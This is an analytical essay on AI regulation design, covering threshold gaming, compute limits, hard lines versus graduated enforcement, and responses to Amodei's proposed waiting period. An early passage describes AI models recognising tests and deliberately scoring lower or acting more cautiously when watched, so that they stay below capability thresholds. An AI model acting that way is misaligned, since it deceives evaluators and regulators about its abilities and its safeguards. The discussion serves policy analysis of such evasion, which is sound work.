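When a duty applies only if tests show that a model has a certain ability, a developer can avoid the duty by testing poorly. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger gives developers a reason not to investigate their models' dangerous properties or disclose what they find. Suppose a quick test has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous ability and a thorough one has a 90% chance. If the discovery would require $5 million in safeguards, choosing the thorough test raises the developer's expected safeguard costs by $3 million, not counting the cost of testing.

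A developer can choose the quick test without being dishonest. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues expected companies to underestimate risks, intentionally or unintentionally, to stay below a threshold. A team with a launch date is likely to accept a reassuring result sooner than a worrying one. Outsiders can't tell intentional underestimates from unintentional ones, so OpenAI's reliance on proxy tests for GPT-5.3-Codex is consistent with gaming but doesn't prove it.

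Models can now distort a test result even when the developer doesn't intend it. Language models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. For example, a model might score 60% on questions it doesn't recognise as a test, but hold back and score 40% on those it does. If it recognises half the questions, it averages 50% and stays below a capability threshold of 55% that it could otherwise exceed.

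A model may also behave more cautiously during a test than it does for customers, which makes safeguards look stronger than they are. Punishing a developer that tested in good faith but overestimated its safeguards would achieve little. Rules would be more useful if they required tests that resemble real use, checks for signs that the model noticed it was being tested, and a wider safety margin when it did.

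### Making the steps harder to game

Using several triggers makes a rule harder to evade only if meeting any one of them is enough for the rule to apply. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can escape them by staying under either. Under China's draft export controls, exceeding any one limit is enough, so a company must stay under all of them to escape. But each additional trigger catches some harmless models. Regulators could instead use compute to determine which developers must answer questions, and measured abilities to determine which ones need stronger safeguards.

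Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model, covering, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A covered company would report at regular intervals on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or uses, so nobody would have to decide whether an update created a new model. Developers could no longer avoid the rules through distillation or internal use, and the rules could also cover weaknesses such as poor protection of research secrets.

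The spending trigger is still a notch, but companies have little reason to exploit it. A company spending $1.1 billion would have to cut at least $100 million of research to escape duties that cost $5 million. It could try to divide the spending between several companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. But courts can already respond to that, for example by treating firms under common control as one, and a sudden reorganisation would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

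Their approach works less well for a small developer with a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues distrust ordinary measures of company size because these measures can miss such a developer and can catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude those huge companies but could still miss the small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread far behind the frontier. A law could combine model-based and company-based rules by covering any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOPs and regulating all of that company's risky activities.

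Developers gain less by stopping short of the line if the regulator can also designate models below it. In the opening example, crossing costs the developer a net $2 million. If it stops short and the regulator has a 50% chance of designating its model anyway, its expected cost in duties is $2.5 million, and it doesn't get the extra training. Crossing becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 40%. The EU's regulator can consider the size of a model and its dataset, its test results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that the compute threshold misses. This power makes it harder for honest developers to know whether their models will be designated, so the criteria need to be public.

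Random audits would address the weakness that French employers exploited. The auditor needs a second record that is hard to falsify, as payroll is in France. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the operators of computing facilities could verify training compute. That works best when a developer rents its chips, because a company that owns its data centres also keeps the logs. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that checking training runs would burden companies and take up scarce officials' time without making anyone safer. Auditing a few randomly chosen runs each year would limit that burden, and developers still wouldn't know who would be audited next.

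Audits also need a penalty large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a large Californian developer understates its compute and avoids duties that would have cost it $5 million. With a maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, it would save money even if it were certain to be caught, unless the state also made it do the overdue work or counted several violations.

Updating a threshold can close off an old way of avoiding it, but California has made updates slow. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, considering how early a developer can know whether it qualifies and whether outsiders can check. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer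 Protection. A developer can therefore plan a model around the current threshold with some confidence that it will still apply when training ends.

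## When is a single hard line the better choice?

A single hard line works best when the first breach could do permanent damage and outsiders can measure whether somebody has crossed the line. Nobody can yet measure most AI dangers well enough for this, so the more detailed proposals put the line on something countable, such as training compute or the number of days before a company deploys a new model. These proposals still need graduated monitoring below the line.

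### The case for a fixed limit

Supporters of hard lines first point to harm that nobody can undo. Suppose a warning makes nine companies out of ten comply, and a fine makes the tenth comply. That works very well for late reports. But if the breach lets thieves take a model's weights, the tenth company has already done the damage by the time it is fined.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, applies this argument to timing. The essay, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticises plans under which a company must convince auditors that each model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't convince them. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Some dangers also arise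 without deployment. For example, a rival could steal the research behind a model that its developer never used.

Governments already require advance approval for some machines. Reed and colleagues cite Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which includes what is effectively a driving test for self-driving vehicles. They argue that supervision after the fact no longer manages risk effectively when an AI acts on its own.

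Rivals who distrust each other can also check compliance with a fixed limit more easily than with a rule that depends on judgement. Inspectors can enforce a limit on training compute by counting chips and hours, but to enforce a ban on unsafe models, the rivals must first agree on what "unsafe" means. Westover adds that a promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe, whereas a company that stops now has shown it is serious by accepting the losses that come with stopping.

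Discretion also attracts lobbying. Westover expects safety arguments to be so complicated, and the standards for judging them so loose, that regulators could favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. Chip exports give this worry some support. The head of BIS reportedly pushed staff to approve H200 licences over other agencies' objections. Under a plain ban, staff would have had no licences to approve.

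Finally, a hard line has no small first fine for companies to treat as a price, the way the parents in Haifa treated theirs. This advantage disappears if the penalty for crossing the line is as small as California's.

### Rules and standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a related choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court or regulator works out much of the content afterwards. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to do the research in advance. Standards take more work each time they apply, because companies have to predict the enforcer's decision and the enforcer has to make it.

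Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 100 cases. Frontier AI has far fewer cases, with about three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favours standards for questions that come up once per model, and rules for questions that come up constantly, such as whether a company has reported its compute this month.

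Schuett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about frontier AI. They recommend that governments start mostly with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. More specific rules would come later. The researchers list the assumptions behind this advice and accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if the assumptions are wrong.

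Westover's essay challenges the assumption that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so Westover expects auditors to approve such models under commercial pressure.

Both positions can be right about different duties. An inspector can judge whether a company protects its weights well or investigates its incidents properly, and a detailed rule about either would soon be out of date. It is much harder to judge whether a model far more capable than its predecessors is safe, so a crude numerical limit may work better there than an expert opinion that nobody can check. But if experts can't tell which models are dangerous, they will also struggle to choose the limit.

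### Existing and proposed hard lines

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. As adopted, it listed eight practices, including scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils for anything other than medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a banned use, compared with €300 million for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

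Some of these bans still require judgment about individual cases. The ban on manipulation applies only if a technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes them significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. This makes it a standard rather than a hard line, although it carries a very large fine, and the European Commission took more than 100 pages of guidelines to explain the article. The ban on police use of live facial recognition has a few exceptions, such as finding an abducted child. Police normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Somebody therefore has to review individual decisions to keep the exceptions from undermining the ban.

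The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. It leaves the exact lines to governments but suggests examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. The ability to self-copy develops by degrees, so inspectors would have to test for its component skills, such as renting a server without help, and require stronger precautions as a model mastered more of these skills.

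The most precise line is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOPs under monitoring. The treaty would also restrict dangerous research, because better algorithms could otherwise produce superintelligence without exceeding the limit.

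To make the limit verifiable, the draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Anyone breaking the limit would therefore have to link many small clusters or hide a large one, and inspectors could look for both.

Even a limit that doesn't mention compute requires accounting for how compute is used. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the figures.

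### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed both a fixed limit and a discretionary power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. The assessments would be due whenever a company began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

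The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. Amodei objects to treating this as binary. It ranges from mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, which Anthropic has used models for over several years, to a future model that might build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei wants to draw a line between these extremes by making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

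The government could also block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined process for these decisions to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In September he considered capping the compute companies use for capabilities research. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because that rewards companies for making models safer. The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the safeguards match the model's capabilities.

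Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on its own models, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Safety and security research is exempt. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Anthropic describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

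### Objections from those who want a pause

Many critics think the plan would barely slow the AI race. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and "you need to stop the car". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concludes that 14 days is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

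Gould and Bostock (2026) quantify the objection in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They argue that the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) so little because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

Suppose building the next model takes 300 units of work, and a company does 2 units a day with its old model or 3 with its new one. If it uses the new model immediately, the work takes 100 days. If it waits 60 days, it does 120 units with the old model and the other 180 with the new one, which takes 120 days in all, a delay of 20 days. These delays add up over several generations of models, and grow if each new model is a bigger improvement on the last.

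The AI Futures Project has made similar estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
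| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Postponing one main training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" of AI improving AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

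These estimates aren't independent evidence, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Still, they are a problem for Amodei, whose September essay, quoted by Gould and Bostock, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A four-month delay would be much shorter than that, unless the agency extended it considerably.

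Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also says Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

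Much of this dispute is about how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, a longer waiting period or a compute cap could provide that time without a treaty. Lifland expects the research to take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so a purely domestic limit would not give researchers enough time wherever Congress set it.

### Objections from those who see regulatory capture

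David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects the plan for the opposite reason. He called it regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). He had already dismissed the September alarm about AI as a political ploy, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

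The suspicion that strict limits would favor the leading AI companies is understandable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for such limits on the same day. A company with billions in revenue can afford embedded evaluators more easily than a challenger can. A waiting period could also protect the leaders, since a company close behind them couldn't immediately use its own new model to catch up.

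Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't burden start-ups. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the reverse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" but strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

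Westover also fears that auditors could be captured and approve dangerous work. Both fears apply most to the power to block particular training runs, because companies can contest each decision. A fixed waiting period leaves them less to contest, mainly its length and which models count as "significantly" more capable.

### How hard lines fail

A single hard line does harm if it is in the wrong place. A compute limit, for example, can be low enough to stop harmless models or high enough to let dangerous ones through. Westover accepts that strict controls could hold development back for too long, which would delay benefits and might let an adversary get ahead. A graduated system has the same problem at every step, but each mistake does less harm.

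A hard line can also become outdated. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, a provision known as the Delaney Clause, and it later did the same for colourings. Scientists then became able to detect much smaller risks. The Food and Drug Administration tried to approve two cosmetic dyes whose estimated lifetime cancer risks were one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), an appeals court ruled that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and applied a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" to them instead.

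The case shows that a hard line can hold even when its enforcer wants to soften it, if the law leaves the enforcer no discretion. The drawback was that the law also banned risks too small to matter. A compute limit would instead become looser over time. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a limit of 10^24 would allow abilities that would have taken 8 × 10^24 at the start.

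A waiting period goes out of date more slowly because it contains no technical measurement. But a company could avoid it with a series of small upgrades, and could avoid California's reports on substantially modified models in the same way. Lifland's estimates rest on the generous assumption that the wait covers every incremental improvement.

Hard lines also soften when enforcers excuse isolated failures. Anthropic once finished a round of safety tests three days late. If a law had required it to stop training because of the delay, officials would probably have looked for a reason not to apply the law. Excusing the first breach may be fair, but other companies then learn that a first breach goes unpunished, and the hard line becomes a graduated system with an unwritten first step. The American denial order against ZTE softened in a similar way.

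Drafters can reduce this pressure by not attaching automatic consequences to breaches that easily happen by accident. Companies also need to leave a margin. If estimates of training compute can be 30% too low, a developer that wants to be certain of staying under 10^24 should plan for no more than 7 × 10^23.

### Graduated steps below a fixed limit

Britain's rules for new drivers combine the two approaches. More serious offences carry more points, and a driver who reaches 6 loses their licence automatically, without anyone having to decide whether they deserve another chance.

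An AI law could work similarly. Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Under their 15% cap, the steps might look like this:

| Share of compute used for capabilities research | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Quarterly reports and occasional random audits |
| 10% to 13% | Monthly reports and an auditor on site |
| 13% to 15% | Daily reports and a plan for staying under the cap |
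| Above 15% | Automatic suspension of capabilities research until an auditor confirms that the company is back under the cap |

Late or careless reports would bring warnings and then daily fines. These steps would catch honest mistakes early and make it harder for a company above 15% to claim it was taken by surprise. But a company that deliberately falsified its reports should face a much larger penalty from the start, since the whole system depends on accurate reports.

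Developers will believe in the limit only if someone else measures their compute. The suspension also has to begin automatically, because an official who had to approve it could be lobbied or lose their nerve. A company could appeal, but it would have to stay suspended in the meantime. The consequence should also be narrow enough that it will be used. Stopping research jobs hurts the developer but not its customers, whereas the June order against Anthropic cut off everyone who used two of its models.

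Lawmakers will sometimes need to change the limit, and they should do so on a published schedule rather than in the middle of a case. Amodei's proposal lets the agency lengthen the wait. If the agency couldn't also shorten it for a particular company, companies would have little reason to lobby for an exception.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. A company that has reached the cap will point to competitors abroad that have no cap, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. Congress could make the limit depend on what other countries do, but then American officials would have to judge China's progress, and companies would lobby them over that judgement instead. A treaty with inspections would remove the need for that judgement, but negotiating one could take longer than the year Larsen and Dean expect their cap to gain.
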